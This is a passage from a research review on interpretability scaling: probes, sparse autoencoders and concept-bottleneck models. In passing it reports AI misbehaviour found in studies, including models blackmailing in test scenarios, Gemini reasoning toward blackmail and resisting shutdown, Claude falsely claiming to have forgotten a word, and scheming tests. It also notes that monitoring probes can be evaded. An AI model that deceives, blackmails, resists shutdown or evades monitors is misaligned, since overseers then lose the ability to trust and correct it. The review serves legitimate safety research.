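This meets only half of the most demanding standard for scaling, which also requires explanations to improve as more compute goes into them. A direction computed from two prompts doesn't get better with a thousand times more compute. Human ingenuity also shifts to other work, as Brooks said it does in deep learning. Someone has to notice each new problem, choose a task and rule out other explanations, so the amount of human work depends on how many problems people find.

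Automation can take over some of that work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations the model computes anyway. The best probes were about as accurate as having Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system seemed to work better still, with the probe deciding clear cases and Flash judging the uncertain 8%, though the margin of error was wide.

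Ordinary probes did badly on long prompts. If a probe averages its scores over 10,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 10 tokens contributes only a thousandth of the average. One of the new designs uses the highest score instead:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a processed version of the activations at token j, and each vₕ is a direction learned in training. For each direction, the probe takes the score of the best-matching token, then adds these scores together, so harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for new probe designs, one of which beat the earlier types.

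These findings helped Google deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. But the findings didn't make the probes much harder for adaptive attackers to fool, which is a serious limitation for a tool meant to stop attackers.

### Whether today's tasks predict tomorrow's models

One commenter on the December post doubted that simple methods would keep working. DeepMind had praised prefilling, in which researchers write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. A smarter model may recognise this trick. The commenter suggested teaching a current model to recognise it and then checking whether methods that read activations are less affected.

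DeepMind's side replied that such a model could test one narrow prediction, but that findings from artificial models often don't generalise. The warning is fair, but it doesn't refute the commenter's main point. Researchers can't find a natural example of a defence that no current model has.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a poor test and miss real deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review that broadly supports the new approach, calls this the risk present throughout it. The Google DeepMind team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and to replace the task when this happens.

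The Sonnet case shows how hard that can be. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found several directions that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. A score based on what the model wrote would have counted all of them as successes. A score based on misbehaviour would have been worse, since it would reward directions that simply make the model behave badly. The score needed to measure whether the model still recognised the test, which nobody could do directly.

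*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that judging methods by task scores crowds out understanding. Methods that look inside a model take extra work but have to compete with methods that don't, so researchers end up keeping whichever methods score best. DeepMind answers that a task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. That works if people choose such tasks, but the advice to try the simplest method first gives them little reason to keep investigating once a method works.

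### Curiosity and basic science

Another commenter thought that this style of reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could decide whether a catastrophe happens. He conceded that people might not know beforehand whether the work had succeeded. The commenter wanted science that would let people know this beforehand, which is also what Gao hopes to get from full understanding.

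The computer scientist David Bau made a similar case to a workshop of interpretability researchers. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who were making spectacles by 1600. Galileo ground his own lenses from their glass and won over Venice's senators with a telescope that could spot distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing useful to see, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was already working on the major questions of his day, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The story supports doing both pragmatic and curiosity-driven work, since Galileo would have had no lenses without the spectacle trade.

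DeepMind largely accepts this. Its researchers disagree among themselves about how much basic science the field needs, but they think basic science already attracts too many people because it is enjoyable. They describe the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to continue, and they allow longer for some kinds of research.

But their best example, the Sonnet work, fits their argument poorly. It began when someone on Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so others shouldn't expect the same success.

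### What the team has delivered since

The team's later work complicates the Sonnet result. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026) ran Gemini through three public sets of tests and examined its reasoning. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in scenarios it clearly recognised as contrived as it did overall. It behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a role-play. In one case, its reasoning described blackmail as the puzzle's solution. These are correlations, so the beliefs may not have caused the behaviour.

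Steering is less useful for a model that already misbehaves. If the model improves after steering, researchers learn little, because the improvement could be a side effect. They have a lead to investigate when a model that seemed perfect misbehaves after steering.

In December 2025 the team couldn't think of a method it expected to beat steering at this task. By May 2026 colleagues at DeepMind had results from a different approach, making the tests realistic enough that models rarely suspected them. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) set coding tasks inside Google's real research code. Gemini models didn't scheme unless the researchers prompted them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. This approach needs no access to activations, which fits the advice to start simple, but it also means that interpretability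 may not be necessary for the problem chosen to show its strengths.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* by Shah and Farquhar lists what the pragmatic approach has produced: the probes in Gemini, investigations into whether suspicious behaviour was malicious, and AI agents that report how a change in training affected a model's behaviour. Other safety projects at DeepMind already use the agents. According to a team update posted by Josh Engels, even extremely simple agents reliably find interesting differences between models.

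These are respectable results for about a year and a half, and more than Potts could point to in August 2025. But they are mostly cases of detecting misuse and explaining behaviour that people had already noticed. Shah and Farquhar think tests that would catch a deliberately deceptive model are hugely important but seem intractable for now. They doubt that the realistic coding tasks would catch a very competent schemer.

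They also expect that future models may stop reasoning in readable text, and they call preparing for this a key goal of their interpretability work. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown. Without readable reasoning, researchers would have to rely much more on activations, and the simplest methods might no longer be enough.

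## What sparse autoencoders gained from more compute

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, are probably the largest attempt so far to use compute to understand models. The method suits the bitter lesson because researchers don't have to decide in advance which features to look for, and more compute can reduce the error that training minimises.

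### Two scaling studies from 2024

At first researchers used SAEs mostly on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on commercial ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the activations at the model's middle layer.

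They chose the settings by training many SAEs with different amounts of compute. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training tokens. With the best split between the two, the training loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same percentage. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of tokens.

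All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. But many features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, which had only about 12 million live features.

One live feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had trained only on text. Another responded to mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelled variable, but ignored the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers suppressed this feature, Claude predicted what a faulty program would have printed without the bug. Randomly chosen features were also significantly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, at least when Claude 3 Opus did the interpreting.

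The following month, Gao and colleagues reported an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They added a training term that used dead features to reduce the remaining error, and started each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. Only 7% of the features ended up dead. In their tests, mostly on GPT-2 small, larger SAEs generally improved on other measures as well as reconstruction. They were more likely to contain a feature that matched a known property, such as sentiment, and removing one feature tended to affect fewer of the model's predictions. However, a large fraction of randomly sampled feature activations, especially for GPT-4, still didn't fit a single clear concept.

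"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also measured how much the reconstruction left out. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which gives a score of zero to a model with that layer's activations set to zero. Setting them to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 10% figure is more informative, though it doesn't mean that the SAE explained 10% of GPT-4.

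### How much compute halves the error

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error L that remains when training has converged, for a dictionary of n features with k active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second doesn't. An error of 1 means that the SAE is no better than always predicting the average activation. With the values they fitted for GPT-4 and 32 active features, the formula becomes approximately

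L = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

To halve the first term, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.163), or about 70. The number of tokens an SAE took to converge also grew, roughly as n^0.65, so an SAE with 70 times as many features needs about 16 times as many tokens. Halving the reducible error therefore takes about 70 × 16, or 1,100, times as much compute.

| Features | Reducible error | Total error | Compute (first row = 1) |
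|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 100 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 110,000 |

Going from 16 million features to 1.2 billion halves the reducible error, but the total error falls by only a sixth.

These figures come from the fitted curve. The researchers didn't have enough compute to train the 16-million-feature SAE until it converged. The last row goes far beyond their experiments and may be too optimistic. Gao and colleagues point out that the n^0.65 trend must break eventually, because each feature would have almost no examples to learn from. If the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to the number of features, halving the reducible error would take about 5,000 times the compute.

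Allowing more active features makes scaling more effective. With 128 active features instead of 32, the formula gives a factor of about 180 for halving the reducible error, and the irreducible error falls slightly, to 0.18. But Gao and colleagues found that simple explanations based on word patterns fit the features less well when more were active. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

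Returns on compute were also slow outside GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted similar laws for SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Each embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a whole text. The error fell as C^−0.11 with 16 active features and as C^−0.16 with 64, where C is compute. Halving the error would take about 550 times as much compute in the first case and about 76 times as much in the second.

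### Why the returns diminish

One reason is that many concepts are rare. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Across the hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods they then checked, an SAE with N live features was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept that appeared at least about once in every N tokens.

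A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues expected the training data to grow in proportion to the number of features. Their largest SAE had 12 million live features, so a dictionary with a billion would have about 83 times as many and need about 83 times as much data. Training it would take roughly 7,000 times the compute.

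A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no dedicated feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But someone who searches a list of features for a rare and dangerous concept could still miss it.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how the rarity of some features can produce a power law in SAE error. If every feature is either present or absent, an SAE with N dictionary entries does best by learning the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is also proportional to i^−(1+α), the remaining error falls as N^−α.

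That theory doesn't explain the part of the error that never shrinks. Gao and colleagues weren't sure beforehand that there would be such a part, but their formulas fitted much better when they included it. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or some structure other than sparse features.

Features that vary continuously could also use up capacity. A model might represent the time of day, for example, as a position on a circle. An SAE can only combine fixed directions, so it may cover the circle with many entries, each responsible for a short arc. Every additional entry makes the reconstruction slightly better, and training may use entries this way instead of learning rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues consider the case where all features are of this kind and the error on each falls as n^−β when it has n entries. If β is smaller than α, the number D of different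 features that the SAE finds grows more slowly than the dictionary:

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

In one simulation, a sparse autoencoder with 100 million dictionary entries found only 3 million features because it used most of the entries to represent a single curved feature.

Nobody knows whether this happens in real models. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial curved features whose strength also varied, the SAEs soon stopped dividing them up. If real curved features vary in strength in a similar way, they may not be a problem for scaling.

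### What Gemma Scope cost

The Anthropic and OpenAI studies each covered one layer of a model that outsiders couldn't inspect. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for a few layers of the 27B version. The release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. Each SAE trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

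Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that training its suite of sparse autoencoders used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate the teacher model's outputs that Gemma learned from. The autoencoders for the 9B model alone used less, because the suite covered three models.

That would be a modest alignment tax, but the dictionaries were small. The widest had about a million features, and only three layers of each of the two smaller models had one that wide. If the GPT-4 scaling law also held for Gemma, halving the reducible error across the suite would take more than 150 times the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

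In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a successor with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters, according to the announcement (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Neither document gives the compute as a share of the models' training compute. The widest dictionaries still had about a million features, so the larger effort went mainly into covering more models and layers, adding transcoders and adapting the tools to the chat versions.

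Tools that span several layers need much more compute than single-layer ones. In the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used for circuit tracing, a feature can contribute to every later layer, so the number of parameters and the compute needed by a straightforward implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by skipping calculations for inactive features, but they trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a forum post by the same team, warns that tracing circuits in larger models can take so much compute that users may prefer dictionaries of 16,000 features to ones of 262,000.

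### Whether better reconstruction made SAEs more useful

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. In Gemma Scope 2, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, but scores for how easily a language model could interpret their features barely changed.

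In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared a linear probe on the model's full activations with probes that could use only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

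The probes trained on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, and some prompts quoted harmful text for a harmless purpose, such as counting its words. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless purposes. They scored each probe by how often it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one:

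- The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.
- Probes with a single SAE feature were much worse and couldn't even fit the training examples.
- Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently lost information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts, so a test on familiar ones would barely have shown the loss.

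The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. An SAE feature for question marks had helped the researchers notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Before the final comparison, they removed this and similar patterns, which the linear probe might otherwise have relied on. Smith and colleagues also admit that the model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could fail this test.

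In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked at a much wider range of classification tasks. They expected SAEs to help under difficult conditions, such as few examples or many wrong labels. The SAE probes won on some datasets, but on average did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, under every condition. Adding SAE probes to a collection of other methods didn't consistently improve results either. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times, until they found a stronger baseline. For instance, SAEs had seemed to help with probes that read a whole text instead of one token, but ordinary probes that use attention to choose the relevant tokens did about as well.

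SAEs also did badly at steering. The *AxBench* benchmark (2025) compares ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers, and even simple baselines beat SAEs on it.

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They were worried because several groups had obtained negative results, while clear successes were rare and mostly came from contrived settings. They decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour.

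### The replies, and SAEs in 2026

In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the positive and negative results by arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts people already know, but are especially powerful for discovering new ones. Most of the negative results involve known concepts, such as harmful intent.

Templeton and colleagues, for example, told Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed that it had. Just before this answer, a feature for internal conflict was active, which the researchers might not have thought to look for. When they amplified it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. In a few cases like this, they also computed a simple direction from the same handful of prompts they had used to find the feature. They could never interpret these directions and could seldom steer with them. This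 is compatible with the DeepMind result, because the linear probe in that study had thousands of labelled examples. SAEs may have an advantage when examples are scarce, as they usually are for a problem that nobody has noticed yet.

But simple methods can also discover unexpected things. Kantamneni and Engels found the same kinds of accidental patterns by reading the ordinary texts that a linear probe scored highest. When researchers had to audit a model as an exercise, searching text by meaning was a good substitute for an SAE. A discovery made with an SAE is therefore weak evidence for the method until someone has tried the same task without one.

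Other researchers think the early comparisons used SAEs badly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervised data to help select and label SAE features. On *AxBench*, these features came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. This suggests that the dictionaries contained useful steering directions and that earlier work had chosen the wrong ones. But supervision removes part of SAEs' appeal, since someone again has to provide examples of the concept.

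Developers have also changed how they train SAEs. As a dictionary grows, a specific feature may take over some cases that a general feature should cover, leaving unexplained gaps in the general one. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use "Matryoshka" training, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on its own. This encourages the SAE to keep broad concepts, and Smith and colleagues saw the method as a sign that some flaws are fixable.

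Smith and colleagues had also asked for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) first measures general statistics of the activations on 500 million tokens, then trains decoders on about 50 million. Each SAE in the first Gemma Scope was trained on at least 4 billion. Savings like these would reduce the compute needed for an SAE of a given size, but rare concepts would still need very large dictionaries.

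McDougall and colleagues found that adding a direct linear path from input to output improved transcoders' reconstruction, because features no longer had to represent the linear parts of the computation. They also confirmed on a small Gemma model that cross-layer transcoders give simpler circuits than single-layer ones. Their team is now more interested in large circuits and in debugging strange behaviour than in new SAE designs. They still list finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines as an open problem.

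## Whether larger models are easier or harder to interpret

The need for larger SAEs on larger GPT-4-family models fits the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret because they represent more. Superposition gives a reason to expect the opposite. If networks mix unrelated features because they have too few neurons, a larger network could keep more of them apart. Both could be true, and a larger model would then have more features that people can read as well as more that they can't.

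### What people could make of vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether scale makes image networks easier to interpret. They compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on a million images and others on 400 million. For each of 767 units, which are neurons or their equivalents, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers.

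Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Their scores were no better for networks with more parameters or more training images, and were lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the smallest network and almost ten years old. Scores also fell sharply when the researchers chose pairs of images that were harder to tell apart.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in this task. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, people still picked the right image 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. Participants could apparently rule out the image that looked like the weakly activating examples. When the researchers measured each network against its own baseline instead of 50%, the ranking of the two networks reversed.

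Their own study, from May 2026, used SAE features instead of single units and set two tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. After seeing examples of a feature, participants either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in their own words. Clicking at random would score about 50, and a perfect click would score 100. The researchers used AI models to rate how well each description fitted the example images (plausibility) and how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature matched (agreement). They analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

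| Model | What it trained on | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. They are about the same size as ViT-B and scored worse than it on all three measures. The only comparison between sizes is ViT-S against the larger ViT-B, and one pair is far too little evidence to establish a trend. ViT-B did better on two measures and about equally well on the third.

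Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's interpretability is largely unrelated to its ability, because interpretability didn't correlate significantly with performance on any of three vision tasks. But with only six models, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant. On two of the tasks, classifying images and marking out the objects in them, every correlation was negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. On the third, the correlations were close to zero. These results therefore don't rule out that more capable vision models are harder to interpret.

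How local a feature was, meaning how small a part of the image it responded to, did predict interpretability, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures. Models that sorted things into broad categories as people do also scored better, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset. Matching people's judgement of fine visual detail made no clear difference. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score was almost nine points above DINOv2's. Developers may therefore be able to make a model easier to interpret by changing how they train it.

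### A language model with labelled concepts

Guide Labs' post *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the strongest claim that larger models can be easier to interpret. The company trains language models with human-readable concepts built in, and its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the method.

The company first used AI to label its training text. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts, and a small model then marked which concepts occurred in each passage. The language model itself is a transformer with an added "concept module" just before the step that chooses a token. The module splits the transformer's final activations h into three parts:

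h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum over the labelled concepts. Each concept has a learned direction, which the module multiplies by its estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. The second part, u, does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever the concepts miss. The step that follows is linear, so the score of any possible next token y is exactly the sum of three contributions:

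score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the list of weights for token y. Anyone can calculate how much each concept raised or lowered the token's score. During training, the model learns to predict text, detect the labelled concepts, use the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, and avoid storing the same information in both.

The company measures interpretability in four ways:

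- **Concept loss** is the error in detecting which labelled concepts occur in a passage.
- **Independence loss** measures how strongly the labelled and unlabelled parts vary together, so lower is better.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from k and u, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- **Concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept promotes most match its label.

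To see how these change with scale, the company trained models with 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. It used four levels of compute, from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. At each level, a larger model had to train on fewer tokens. With 5 billion parameters, even the highest level allows fewer than 10 billion tokens. One family of models predicted the next token, and the other was a diffusion family, which fills in hidden tokens and can do so in any order within a block. The company then fitted each measure m to the number of parameters P and training tokens D:

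m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^(−α) + A_D D^(−β))

The constant e is the value the measure approaches with unlimited scale, and α and β determine how fast it gets there as parameters or tokens increase. All four measures improved with compute in both families. More parameters mainly helped the module detect concepts and keep the labelled and unlabelled parts separate, and more data mainly helped concepts match their labels. The formula explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, while a formula based only on total compute explained 49% to 75%.

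### Testing the claim on a larger model

The company then trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. This took about 250 times as much compute as training its largest test models, so it was a demanding test of the formulas. The last column gives the results after further training to follow instructions.

| Measure | Prediction from compute | Prediction from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
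|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The predictions were close for three of the measures. Guide Labs emphasises that independence loss was better than its compute formula predicted. But the loss was two and a half times as high as the more detailed formula predicted, and after instruction training it was worse than both formulas predicted.

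More data didn't always help during the main training run either. Concept alignment peaked near 4 in the first third, then fell to 3.73. Independence loss rose sharply in the final third. The company blames the later part of its training schedule, which hid more of the text and replaced more of the correct labels with the model's own guesses. The company had not seen the problem in its small experiments.

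A more basic limitation is that all four measures concern the module. Training directly rewards most of what they measure, so it isn't very surprising that they improve with more compute. The module also comes after all the transformer's layers, so it might show that the concept of legal liability made a refusal more likely, but not how the transformer decided that liability was relevant. If a model planned to deceive someone, most of the planning would happen before the module. Concept contribution also includes unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one, so a high score doesn't mean that most of the output comes from concepts with human-readable labels.

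In a small study, eight annotators saw lists of words typical of a concept and rated possible labels for it. They gave the AI-written labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and the human-written ones 3.50. These ratings support the concept library, but nobody asked people whether the larger models were easier to understand.

Steering is a more practical test. A judge model rated how well Steerling worked a given concept into its text and how fluent the text was. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, steering through the concept module scored 1.02 and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Some rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Further training that included steering raised the steering score to 1.15, about the same as the earlier score for prompting. These are modest results for a model built to be controllable. They also come from the company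 itself, which has a commercial interest in them because it offers Steerling through a product called Clarity.

### The cost of building interpretability in

The company describes the concept module's performance penalty as small and fixed at every scale. Among its next-token models, the best loss at each level of compute C fell as C^(−0.060) without the module and as C^(−0.070) with it. For the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. The models with the module were therefore catching up as compute increased, probably because the concept library stayed the same size, so the module made up 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling's.

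These results are evidence against a performance penalty that keeps growing, but they don't establish how large it would be for a frontier model. If the fitted trends continued, models with the module would eventually overtake ordinary ones, but the company thinks the trends are too steep to last. The company refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the levels it lists for models with the module, other than Steerling, span only a factor of 31.

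Steerling's library of 33,732 concepts may be far too small for a frontier model, since SAEs have already extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger library could also require many more parameters. Each labelled concept in Steerling takes about 8,000 parameters, so a million would need about 8 billion, as many as the rest of the model. The company could compress the labelled concepts, as it did with the unlabelled ones.

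Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests, compared with 57.8 for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction training the gap was wider, 33.6 against 45.4 for five such models on a partly different set of tests. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so these gaps don't isolate how much the module lowers scores.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts bottlenecks throughout the network instead of one at the end. Before each MLP layer, a bottleneck rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, much as an SAE does. The MLP receives only the rewritten version, so it can't use information that isn't in the active features.

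A learned dictionary at every layer would take too much memory, so the researchers calculate each feature's direction from its number in the dictionary. They write the number in binary. For each of the d positions in the activation list, a fixed rule picks some of the binary digits and counts the ones among them. An even count gives 1/√d and an odd count gives −1/√d. The number 5, for example, is 101 in binary. If the rule picks the first and last digits, it finds two ones, so the entry is positive. With a carefully chosen set of rules, the overlap between any two directions is at most

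2/√d + 1/d

An overlap of 1 would mean the directions were identical. The limit is about 0.06 for the smaller of the two main model sizes and 0.04 for the larger.

The smaller model has 205 million parameters and the larger 1.3 billion, both within the range of OpenAI's GPT-2 models. Compared with ordinary transformers, the smaller needed 9.4 times as many training tokens to reach about the same loss, and each token took about 1.5 times as long to process. For the larger, the figures were 6.7 and 1.2. Multiplying each pair gives about 14 times the training time for the smaller model and 8 times for the larger, which matches the researchers' overall estimate of 8 to 14 times. This alignment tax of 700% to 1,300% is much lower than for weight-sparse transformers but far above the 100% that ARC's Neyman considered small. The tax was lower for the larger model, but two sizes are too few to show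 that it keeps falling.

Mack and colleagues had to edit fewer bottleneck features than SAE features to change a model's answer on three known tasks, including the one about Mary and John. But the bottleneck features were harder to explain in an automated test, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two SAE designs. The bottlenecks also leave the attention layers unchanged. In early experiments, putting bottlenecks before attention made the features less interpretable.

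### Labelled concepts and Sutton's warning

Guide Labs' library looks like the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton warned about. It consists of human categories that the company fixed before training, and most of them describe what a text is about. A more capable model may need concepts that people have no words for.

The library differs from Deep Blue's chess rules in two ways. First, software did most of the labelling and the same library served every model size, so the human work didn't have to grow with the model. Second, the model can also use the unlabelled concepts and the leftover part ε. The company tried removing ε to force every prediction through the concepts, but performance dropped so much that it kept ε, which left part of each prediction unexplained. Sutton would have expected a drop like this, since the model evidently uses information that doesn't fit into about 135,000 concepts.

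His warning would apply more clearly if better models relied less on the labelled concepts. Concept contribution can't show whether they do, because it combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. The company could check by reporting the two separately.

The parity bottleneck has no built-in knowledge of language or the world. Its directions mean nothing until training gives them a use, so it is closer to convolution than to a library of concepts. But its features, like those of an SAE, need labelling after training. Guide Labs largely avoids this by choosing the labels first.

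### Ordinary language models

Developers don't normally build either kind of bottleneck into frontier models, so these results show what different training could achieve rather than what happens in frontier models now. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied ordinary language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of separately trained models on the same text and looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match. If x is the number of neurons in a model, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as

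x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The largest models had about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest, 2 million compared with 40,000. The formula implies that they had 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, but that the Rosetta share of all neurons was only between a seventh and a third of that in the smallest models.

The Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, but the other neurons did not. One Rosetta neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

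The researchers explain both trends by assuming that networks give each of the most important features its own neuron and make the rest share. Suppose the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The number of features with their own neuron then grows as x^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons, x. Larger models therefore keep more features separate, consistent with the hopeful expectation, but the number of neurons that mix features grows faster.

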